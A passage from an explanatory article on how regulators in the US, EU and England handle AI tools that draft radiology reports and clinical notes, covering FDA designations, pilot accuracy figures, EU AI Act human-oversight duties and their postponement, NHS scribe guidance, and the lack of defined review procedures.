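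These designations do not permit sale. As of June 25, according to Palmer, the FDA had not authorized any tool that drafts reports from images. Hospitals and practices, including some in Radiology Partners, were using such tools in research studies approved by ethics boards. Harrison.ai's product was still investigational in late November. According to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, only 16% of breakthrough devices have received marketing authorization.

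A designation can also be much narrower than the product. First Read is meant to cover more than 100 findings, but Aidoc (2026) says the product's designation applies to four life-threatening ones. The same announcement lists automation bias among the known risks of AI-written reports.

Harrison.ai's announcement describes a pilot reader study in which drafts cut reporting time by 49% compared with unaided reading (95% confidence interval 43% to 54%). In internal tests on 14 important types of finding, the drafts contained an average of 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. This is promising, but 63% is an upper limit on the share of those omissions that the drafts could prevent, because the radiologist still has to believe the draft. The announcement gives no matching figure for abnormalities that the drafts wrongly added.

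False findings become a bigger problem as a tool covers more of the report. If a draft covered 100 possible findings and wrongly reported each one in 1% of patients who don't have it, a healthy patient's draft would contain one false finding on average. Reducing the rate to 0.1% would still put a false finding in about one draft in ten. An error rate that looks acceptable for a single finding may therefore be far too high for a full report. Executives at Cognita and RadNet's DeepHealth told Palmer that companies cannot test every finding separately, and that a draft also has to get details such as location, severity and change over time right.

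### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. An image-based drafting tool would probably be one, because it would usually count as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stay aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name.

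Hospitals cannot yet rely on this protection. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duty by a year, to August 2, 2028, for AI in products covered by EU safety law, which include medical devices, according to National Law Review. Even then, the rules will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly. A drafting tool bought in 2027 could therefore stay in use for years without being subject to the oversight duty. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, which may matter for public hospitals. The Commission may also relax individual requirements where medical-device law already gives equivalent protection.

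The same regulation also weakened the AI Act's training requirement. Organizations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. This may make little difference to errors in reports, since physicians trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice in the earlier trial.

### NHS guidance on AI scribes

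Much of the official guidance in England concerns AI scribes. According to Sinclair McAusland in *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*, the UK's medical regulator treats a scribe as a medical device if its summaries serve a medical purpose. The FDA's distinction between images and text therefore doesn't apply everywhere.

Before healthcare organizations introduce a scribe, NHS England tells them to appoint a clinical safety officer, identify the main risks, assess data protection and complete the documents for DCB0160, an NHS safety standard for organizations that use health software (HTN, *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption*, 2025). The second version of its guidance, *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, adds points on pilot projects and ties it to a national registry of suppliers.

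In *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, NHS England tells clinicians to check that their organization has approved the product and to find out which rules apply. Patients do not have to give explicit consent when a scribe is used for their own care, but organizations must be open about using one, as Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (April 2026) reported.

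These steps can keep unsuitable products out of clinics and prepare staff for known risks. But an approved product can still produce a wrong note, so the clinician has to check each one.

### What counts as a review

The FDA guidance and Article 14 both assume that a person will review the AI's output, but neither specifies how a clinician should check it. Neither requires the radiologist to look at the image before reading the draft, spend a minimum time on it or approve each sentence separately. The American College of Radiology's practice parameter does require radiologists to proofread the final report, but proofreading alone would not expose a false "no left pneumothorax".

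For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 of the EU AI Act forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. It has no similarly specific procedure for medical reports.

Flexibility has advantages, since a fixed procedure could slow down simple cases and become outdated as the tools improve. But flexibility also leaves much to local policy. US states, medical boards and hospitals can all set stricter requirements, and a hospital could require radiologists to record their own reading before they see any AI text. Without such a requirement, the signature on a report doesn't show whether the radiologist studied the image for two minutes or glanced at the draft for five seconds.
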